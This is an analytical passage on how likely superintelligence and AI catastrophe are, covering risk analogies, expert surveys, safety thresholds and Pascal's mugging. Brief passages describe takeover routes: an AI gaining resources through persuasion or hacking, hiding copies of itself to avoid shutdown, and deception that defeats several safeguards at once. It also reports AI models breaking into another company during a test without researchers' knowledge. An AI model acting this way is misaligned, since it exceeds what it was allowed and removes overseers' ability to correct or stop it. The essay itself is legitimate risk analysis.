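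Astronomers can estimate the chance of a black hole passing near Earth because they can count stars and measure their speeds. Nobody can estimate the chance of superintelligence this way, since no one has built one and we have no other planets on which to see how often it happens. This doesn't make superintelligence likely, but it means a critic can't assume its probability is as tiny as the black hole's.

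The fact that superintelligence has never existed doesn't show that its probability is tiny. As far as anyone knows, there was no nuclear explosion on Earth in the 4.5 billion years before July 1945. Someone who used that record to estimate the risk for the next year would have put it at about one in several billion, yet people set off more than two thousand by the end of the century. The record was a poor guide because nobody had been trying to build a bomb until its last few years.

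Even experts assessing a real machine can choose a risk figure that is much too low. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, recalls that NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a Space Shuttle, while its engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The shuttles flew 135 times and two were lost with their crews, or about 1 in 68. Price argues that for new technologies there is often no alternative to experts' rough judgements, because doing nothing is also a choice.

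A critic would need extraordinary confidence to treat superintelligence like a passing black hole. The first estimate gives a black hole about one chance in 2.6 trillion of coming close in the next century. If the chance that anyone builds a superintelligence in that time were only one in a million, superintelligence would still be more than two million times as likely as the black hole. A law of nature or a proof might justify that much confidence, but the arguments for impossibility don't include either.

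A superintelligence might be harmless, so the critic could fairly say that only the chance of a catastrophe should count. Even if only one superintelligence in a thousand would cause a catastrophe, that chance would be one in a billion, still thousands of times higher than for the black hole.

Physicists also understand how a black hole would get here. It would move under gravity, and astronomers have tested the law of gravity on planets and stars for centuries. Nobody has a comparable theory of how to build a superintelligence. An unknown obstacle could make it much harder than optimists expect, or one discovery could make it much easier.

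The collider reviewers had a similar problem, because nobody knew whether extra dimensions existed or whether Hawking radiation was real. They could still assess the risk because cosmic rays had already caused similar collisions many times on Earth and on old stars, which survived. Superintelligences have never arisen naturally in large numbers, so AI researchers have no similar record of survival to check.

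The biggest difference is that nobody is trying to bring a black hole to Earth. Several companies say they are trying to build AGI or superintelligence, and they spend tens of billions of dollars on the computers. They may fail, but their chance of success depends on what they do, unlike the chance that a black hole drifts past. In this respect, superintelligence is more like the collider, which people checked for safety before they turned it on.

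### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars is better than the black hole comparison because it concerns something people would do themselves. Mars could become overpopulated only after people had settled there and raised children for generations. They would see the problem coming and have plenty of time to deal with it. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy report that Ng also thought the future was too uncertain for worries about advanced AI to be meaningful, and that researchers should work on immediate, clearly defined problems.

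Russell also replied that Ng's remark appeals to the intuition that people are very unlikely even to try to move billions of people to Mars. But people are already putting huge resources into more capable AI, he said. He thought a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would "breathe, drink, or eat" when they arrived.

Russell is right about how much money and effort is going into AI, but that doesn't settle which comparison is better, because his version also makes the danger come sooner. Overpopulation on Mars would take generations, while settlers without air would die within minutes. Ng's comparison is closer if the dangers of AI grow slowly and visibly, so that people can respond as problems appear, and Russell's is closer if the first system able to do great harm arrives with little warning.

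The computer scientist Michael Littman gave a stronger reason for waiting in a 2015 interview that Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy quote. He compared designing safety measures for AGI to "trying to engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars". An engineer can't do much useful work on airbags without knowing what the vehicle will be like. The objection was more persuasive in 2015 than it is today, because researchers can now experiment on AI systems that write software and win forecasting tournaments. But a superintelligence might work quite differently from these systems, in which case some of today's safety research would be wasted.

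### What effort and money can't guarantee

Effort can make an event more likely, but only if the method can work. Alchemists tried for well over a thousand years to turn lead into gold, sometimes with money from kings. Isaac Newton wrote about a million words on alchemy. The alchemists all failed because they used chemical reactions, which rearrange atoms but don't change one element into another.

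The alchemists' goal was physically possible, however. Turning lead into gold requires removing three protons from each lead nucleus, and the LHC does this when it makes lead nuclei fly past each other at nearly the speed of light. Between 2015 and 2018 it produced about 86 billion gold nuclei, which together weighed about 29 trillionths of a gram. The alchemists had no means of doing this, and it is still not a practical way to get rich.

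A simple formula shows how effort affects the chance of success:

P = f × (1 − (1 − q)^t)

Here f is the chance that the method can work at all, q is the chance of succeeding in any one year if it can, and t is the number of years. If f is 50% and q is 5%, the chance of success is about 20% within ten years and 39% within thirty. If extra money doubles q to 10%, the chance within ten years rises to 33%. But no amount of money or time can raise the chance above 50% unless somebody finds a better method.

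Failure should also lower people's confidence in the method. After thirty years without success at the original 5%, someone who began with f at 50% should lower it to about 18%. After a thousand years, as with alchemy, f should be almost zero.

AI researchers have worked since the 1950s without building a superintelligence, and critics can count those decades against them. But the formula treats every year as either complete success or complete failure, which suits alchemy better than AI because the alchemists never got any closer to making gold. AI researchers have gone from programs that played poor chess to systems that beat every human player, and more recently to systems that do well at a wide range of intellectual tasks. This progress is evidence that their methods work for much of what a superintelligence would have to do, though those methods may not be enough to build one.

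Nuclear fusion is a better comparison than alchemy for a critic who expects AI to disappoint. Physicists have known since the 1930s that fusion powers the stars, and governments have spent heavily since the 1950s on trying to reproduce it in a power station. Researchers have made progress. In December 2022 a laboratory in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a pellet of fuel and got 3.15 megajoules back. But the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid, and nobody has yet built a fusion power station. Szilard's chain reaction, by contrast, went from an idea to a working reactor in nine years.

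## How small a probability must be before it can be ignored

Critics who call superintelligence too unlikely to worry about seldom say how unlikely they think it is, or how unlikely a danger must be before people can ignore it. *The Illusion Of AI’s Existential Risk*, by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, calls human extinction by a rogue AI "extremely unlikely". *Don’t Worry about Superintelligence* (Agar, 2016) calls an unfriendly superintelligence "very improbable". Neither essay gives a number, so nobody can compare the danger with other dangers or show that the claim is wrong.

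### Two probabilities and a threshold

The chance that superintelligence causes a catastrophe by some date has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(someone builds it) × P(catastrophe if they do)

A critic can argue that superintelligence is unlikely, or that it would be unlikely to end in catastrophe. Someone who puts the chance of superintelligence this century at 1%, and the chance that it would end in catastrophe at 50%, gets a 0.5% chance of catastrophe overall. Someone who puts those two chances at 80% and 1 in 160 gets the same result.

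Whether a 0.5% probability is small enough to ignore depends on what is at stake. Most people would ignore a 1 in 200 chance of rain, but hardly anyone would board a plane with a 1 in 200 chance of crashing. So a critic who argues that superintelligence is too unlikely to worry about needs both an estimate of its probability and a threshold below which that probability can be ignored.

Critics who rely on the first part being small are betting that AI researchers will fail. Russell, quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), compares this to driving towards a cliff and trusting that the car will run out of petrol first. In this comparison he assumes there is a cliff, but whether there is one depends on the second part.

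### When experts expect human-level AI

Most forecasts concern AGI or something like it. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts and superforecasters about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* counts a system as AGI only if it outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person.

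The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming they would, the experts' median year for that agreement was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median year was 2047. Multiplying the experts' figures gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. These estimates are rough because they combine medians from different questions.

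Since 2016, AI Impacts has asked researchers who publish at leading AI venues when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. In the first survey, researchers gave this a 50% chance of happening by 2061. That date moved to 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The fourth survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, came out in September 2026 with answers from December 2024. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives the new date as 2042.

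These dates depend heavily on the wording, so the researchers evidently don't have a settled date in mind. When AI Impacts asked when machines could fully automate every occupation, the researchers' answer was 2098. A machine that does every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the two dates should be close, but they are 56 years apart. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap in the previous survey.

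Forecasts of superintelligence itself are scarcer. In October 2026 the website Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* gives the results. About 6% thought superintelligence already existed, 21% said it might arrive in six to ten years, and 13% said it might take more than 25 years. The survey is weak evidence because the sample is so small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is among those predicting an early date. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites the group's November 2026 update, titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

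### Estimates of catastrophe

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 and tried to persuade one another. In the results, published in 2023, the experts' median estimate was about 3% and the superforecasters' was 0.38%. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* also reports the experts' figure. The two groups hardly moved closer together, despite months of discussion and prizes for good forecasts and arguments.

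AI Impacts asks researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In the latest survey, the median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. AI Impacts also combined the answers to three versions of the question. Of the 1,489 researchers who answered, 51% put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

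| Who answered | Outcome | Median chance |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | extinction from AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2016 and 2022 surveys | an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as extinction | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2023 survey | extinction or similar disempowerment | 5% |
| AI researchers, 2024 survey | extinction or similar disempowerment | 10% |

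The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, which mentions another survey with a similar question and an answer of only 2%.

The highest median is 26 times the lowest, but the questions differ. Disempowerment includes a future in which people survive but permanently lose control to machines, and the survey question in the last two rows has no deadline. All these questions cover AI in general, so the answers may include disasters that don't require superintelligence, such as terrorists using a chatbot to help them make a virus. The risk from superintelligence alone could be smaller than these estimates.

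Researchers also disagree widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) shows that in the 2023 survey the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The study also put the question to 241 language models, but their answer of about 10% adds little evidence because language models learn from what people have written, including articles about these surveys.

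Some well-known researchers give higher figures for shorter periods. Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, told his followers in September 2026 that he saw a greater than 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work led to today's neural networks, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

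### How accurate the forecasters are

Nobody can check a forecast of extinction in time to learn from it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions whose answers became known within months or a few years, mostly about politics and economics. That record gives some reason to prefer their estimate of 0.38% to the experts' 3%, but their accuracy may not carry over to an unprecedented event.

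Both groups have tended to underestimate AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI about a 2% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it about 9%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. When the 2026 panel was asked how long a task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, the median expert said 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster said 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR had already published a figure of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to both year-end forecasts.

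The AI Impacts surveys also suggest that forecasters underestimated AI progress. Over eight years, researchers' expected wait for high-level machine intelligence fell from 45 years to 18. These mistakes are evidence that the first factor in the product is larger than forecasters used to think. They are much weaker evidence about the second, because AI can improve quickly without killing anyone.

The survey samples have weaknesses too. AI Impacts sent its latest invitation to 19,874 email addresses, and 10% responded. People who think AI will change the world may be more likely to answer, which would make the dates too early. But Portfolio notes that the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The estimates of catastrophe seem to depend less on wording than the dates do. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says that in 2023 four versions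 of the question had similar results, with a median of 5% on three and 10% on the other.

### Risks that governments act on

Government spending on asteroids provides one threshold. If a ten-kilometre asteroid hits Earth once every hundred million years, as estimated earlier, the chance of an impact is one in a million per century. An estimate cited in *Probing the Improbable* is ten times lower. Part of the spending goes to finding smaller asteroids, which hit far more often and could destroy a city.

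Richards and colleagues argue the other way, saying that people spend relatively little on the danger from asteroids because an impact is improbable, and they would treat rogue AI similarly. But the superforecasters' estimate for AI, the lowest in the table, is several thousand times the chance of such an impact. Someone who accepts an 80% chance of superintelligence by 2100 and thinks an AI catastrophe is no more likely than such an impact has to believe that superintelligence would have at most about a 1 in 800,000 chance of causing a catastrophe.

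Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, treats a 1 in 10,000 yearly risk of death as the most that a site may impose on a member of the public. It regards a yearly risk of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. For a single accident that kills fifty or more people, its limit is 1 in 5,000 a year.

If we spread the tournament's estimates evenly over the years to 2100, the experts' 3% becomes about 1 in 2,600 a year. A chemical plant with that chance of killing fifty people would break the rule. The superforecasters' 0.38% becomes about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is within both that rule and the limit for individuals, but fifty times the level that the regulator regards as broadly acceptable. Nobody designed these limits for extinction, which would kill eight billion people. Engineers can also usually base their estimates for a chemical plant on records of how often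 valves and pipes fail, while forecasters have no such records for extinction.

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged 18 kinds of AI risk more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. The study calls 10% a descriptive reference level and "not an objective threshold". IDM's description of the study makes 10% sound like a firmer limit by reporting that many risk frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". The study's definition of catastrophe also included losses of $100 billion, which a single hurricane can cause.

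### The chance that the argument is wrong

A critic might reply with an argument that the true risk is far below any of these thresholds. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg show in *Probing the Improbable* why such an argument may not justify such a small number. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

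The argument provides only P(X|A), the chance of the catastrophe if it is sound. The reader still has to allow for the chance that the argument contains a mistake.

Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. Its argument looks solid, so we give it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw. If it does, we think the disaster is still unlikely, at 1 in 10,000. The formula gives

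10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the figure in the report. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the report had said one in a trillion instead, the answer would still be about one in ten million.

A 1 in 1,000 chance is a low estimate of how likely the report is to be flawed. One statistical study that Ord and colleagues cite estimated that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked as carefully as the best ones do. Another found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most were slips in rounding or copying. The theory can also be wrong, or someone can apply it incorrectly. An astronomer calculating an asteroid's path might use the right law of gravity and make no arithmetic mistakes but leave out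 a planet whose pull affects the path.

If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, so the collider reviewers were right to look for several arguments. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* reports that Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of a black-hole disaster at the LHC below 10⁻⁴⁰. Having several arguments doesn't support a figure that low, because no human argument is that reliable.

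The formula also applies to arguments that superintelligence is impossible. Suppose a critic is 99% sure that such an argument is sound, and would put the chance of superintelligence this century at 30% if it isn't. The overall chance is then 0.3%. If one superintelligence in ten would cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.03%, or about 1 in 3,300, which is 300 times the asteroid's.

People who are nearly certain of disaster must also allow for the chance that their argument is wrong. Suppose an argument puts the chance of catastrophe at 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that the argument is flawed. If the risk is only 5% when the argument is flawed, the overall chance of catastrophe falls to about 90%.

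Finding a flaw in an argument against a feared event doesn't make the event likely. If someone discovers a mistake in a proof that fairies don't exist, fairies remain extremely unlikely, because there is no evidence that they exist. Estimating P(X|not A), the probability of the event if the argument is flawed, requires separate evidence. For superintelligence, that evidence includes the existence of the brain and the progress of AI systems so far.

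### Arguments with many steps

Another way to reach a small number is to list everything that would have to happen first. In a 2021 report on AI that seeks power, Carlsmith broke the danger into six steps, starting with the development of suitable AI by 2070 and ending with a permanent catastrophe for humanity. He estimated each step on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened, and multiplied:

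0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%

He later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Small changes to the probability of each step change the result a lot. Subtracting ten percentage points from each lowers the result to 1.6%, while adding ten to each (up to a maximum of 100%) raises it to nearly 13%.

Richards and colleagues make a similar case without multiplying probabilities. They say an AI could cause extinction only after passing several "checkpoints" at which people could stop it. AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have reason to keep people alive until machines ran everything from mines to chip factories. Reaching that point would take a long time, partly because robots improve more slowly than software. An AI would also need control of weapons of mass destruction to kill people directly, and governments can refuse to give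 it that control.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, lay out this argument as premises and add two more checkpoints: the decision to build a superintelligence and the chance to switch it off. They think the checkpoints after its creation are unreliable. A superintelligence would be better than people at persuasion and hacking, so it might obtain money, resources or weapons without permission, and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off.

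This reply shows that the later checkpoints could fail, but it doesn't justify treating success at all these things as likely. A superintelligent machine would by definition have great ability, but it would not necessarily control a power station. As Richards and colleagues say, a machine that still needed human engineers would have a strong reason not to kill them. However, that is a reason to wait until it no longer needed them, and the protection would weaken as companies automated more of the economy for their own benefit.

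Swoboda and colleagues have more confidence in the checkpoint before anyone builds a superintelligence, but it would work only if people could recognise a dangerous system in advance and agree not to build it. They note that no leading company joined the six-month pause that an open letter called for in 2023. But Insider.gr, citing *Bloomberg*, reported that by September 2026 the head of Anthropic had called for slower development and the head of OpenAI had told staff he was open to it, though neither statement was an agreement to stop.

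Insider.gr also reports that in July OpenAI revealed its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, without the knowledge of the researchers running it. Agar predicted in 2016 that early AI agents would be clumsy, so people would notice their bad behaviour and correct it. The incident partly fits his prediction, since OpenAI found out and nobody died. But nobody stepped in before the break-in, which is a poor sign for checkpoints that depend on people noticing in time.

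Multiplying the probabilities of separate steps can make a risk look too small in several ways, most seriously by treating failures as independent. If four safeguards each have a 10% chance of failing, and the failures are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.01%. But if there is a 5% chance that the AI is good enough at deception to defeat all four, the chance that they all fail is at least 5%, or 500 times as high.

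A list of steps may also leave out other routes to the same result. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes that extinction need not begin with the collapse of civilisation, so an estimate that requires a collapse first will miss some of the danger. Being cautious about each step can also make the total too low. Someone who gives 90% to each of ten steps that are really 99% certain gets about 35% for all ten together, instead of about 90%.

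It is just as easy to overestimate a probability. A vivid story about an AI takeover can hide steps whose probability the teller never estimated. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* gives an example of this too. The collapse of civilisation would not by itself mean extinction, because something would still have to kill the survivors, including people in remote places. Anyone who treats collapse and extinction as one step will overestimate the chance of extinction.

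### Pascal's mugging

The sceptic's best case, which doesn't need an exact probability, begins with a puzzle called Pascal's mugging. Yudkowsky coined the name, and Bostrom made it better known in 2009. In one version, a stranger asks you for £10 and promises to save a trillion lives by magic. You think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth. But a trillion lives multiplied by one in a trillion is one life, and £10 is a low price for saving a life. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise to save more lives.

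Almost everyone agrees that you should keep your money. So something must be wrong with multiplying a huge stake by a tiny probability and acting on the answer. The critic says people who worry about superintelligence do this.

Richards and colleagues make the accusation by comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad. Infinity times any probability above zero is still infinity, so a person who reasons like this can never rank one danger below another. This is a fair objection to Yampolskiy, who multiplied a tiny probability by an infinite value, but it doesn't apply to someone who says the probability is 5%. As Price replies, the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are "very far from tiny".

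Richards and colleagues also argue that most AI researchers can't really believe in the danger, because they keep working on AI and don't want governments to control it like nuclear weapons. They suspect that researchers see extinction as a distant likelihood. But *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that in the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. People may keep working despite such a belief because they expect large benefits or think others would build the technology anyway.

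### Rules for ignoring tiny probabilities

Some philosophers would deal with the mugger by treating every probability below a certain threshold as zero. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, because men of that age don't normally worry about that risk. Bradley Monton defended a modern version in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019). He lets individuals set their own thresholds and puts his at about 1 in 2 quadrillion (2 × 10¹⁵).

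The rule has drawbacks. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2024), imagine a long series of trades. You start with one more year of good life, guaranteed. Each trade multiplies the number of years by ten and your chance of getting them by 0.999, so the first gives you a 99.9% chance of ten years. Each trade looks like a good deal, but after 10,000 of them you have only about one chance in 22,000 of living any longer, though you would then live for an unimaginably long time.

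Anyone who refuses to end up there has to turn down one of the trades, rejecting a prize ten times as large to avoid a tiny loss of probability. Beckstead and Thomas call this timid, and they call accepting every trade reckless. The only alternative is to say that each option is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first. They prove that every theory has at least one of these faults, so defenders of the discounting rule can reply that their opponents have problems too.

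Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argues that people who refuse to let tiny chances of enormous value decide what they do face a strange problem. They may have to base moral choices on facts that those choices can't affect, such as how well people lived in an ancient civilisation.

Whether a risk falls below a threshold also depends on how one divides it up. A one-in-a-million risk of death looks negligible to each person who faces it, but a factory that imposes it on ten million people will kill ten of them on average.

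These rules apply to superintelligence only if its risk is tiny. The superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, or about 1 in 260, is 38 times Buffon's threshold and more than seven trillion times Monton's. To use either rule, a sceptic first has to show that even the lowest estimate in the table is much too high.

Suppose a sceptic is 99% sure that all the estimates are worthless guesses and that the true risk is zero. The remaining 1% chance that the superforecasters are right still leaves a risk of 1 in 26,000, which is below Buffon's threshold but 38 times the asteroid risk. The mugger could use the same reasoning, so the 1% has to come from a real reason to take the forecasters seriously. The reasons here are their record on other questions and the progress of AI.

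### Whether action would change the outcome

A more careful sceptic can accept a risk of several per cent and ask how much anyone can reduce it. The value of a decision depends on the difference it makes. If a large international programme reduced a 3% risk by a tenth, it would have about one chance in 330 of preventing the catastrophe. Someone who contributed a millionth of that effort would have about three chances in a billion of preventing it.

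By Buffon's rule, that person should do something else. But the same rule implies that no contributor should take part, although together they would achieve a lot. It also implies that most people should not vote in a national election, since one vote seldom has more than a tiny chance of deciding the result. Monton's threshold is low enough that it would not rule out contributing.

The harder objection is that the programme might not reduce the risk, or might increase it. Safety research could make AI more useful and so speed up its development. Richards and colleagues warn that limits on publishing AI models, which might help contain a superintelligence, could also reduce transparency and strengthen monopolies. If a policy is as likely to do harm as good, a high risk of catastrophe is not a reason to adopt it.

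Delaying AI research would also delay its benefits. Agar expects machine learning to help with cancer, poverty and climate change. He compares AI research to a morning jog, which slightly raises the chance of a heart attack that day but is worth it for the exercise. The comparison works if the risk is as small as he believes. But few people would go jogging if it had a 3% chance of killing them, and a jogger doesn't put anyone else's life at risk.

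Attention is limited too, and Richards and colleagues fear that talk of extinction diverts it from the harm AI already does. Swoboda and colleagues found no good evidence that this has happened. But money spent on one problem still can't be spent on another.

Neither Agar nor Richards and colleagues recommend ignoring superintelligence. Agar says it is good that some people are concerned about it, though he says the same of alien invasion. Richards and colleagues support some research into unlikely causes of extinction and object only to giving superintelligence the same priority as climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Whether they are right to object depends on how large those other risks are and how much extra effort would reduce each.
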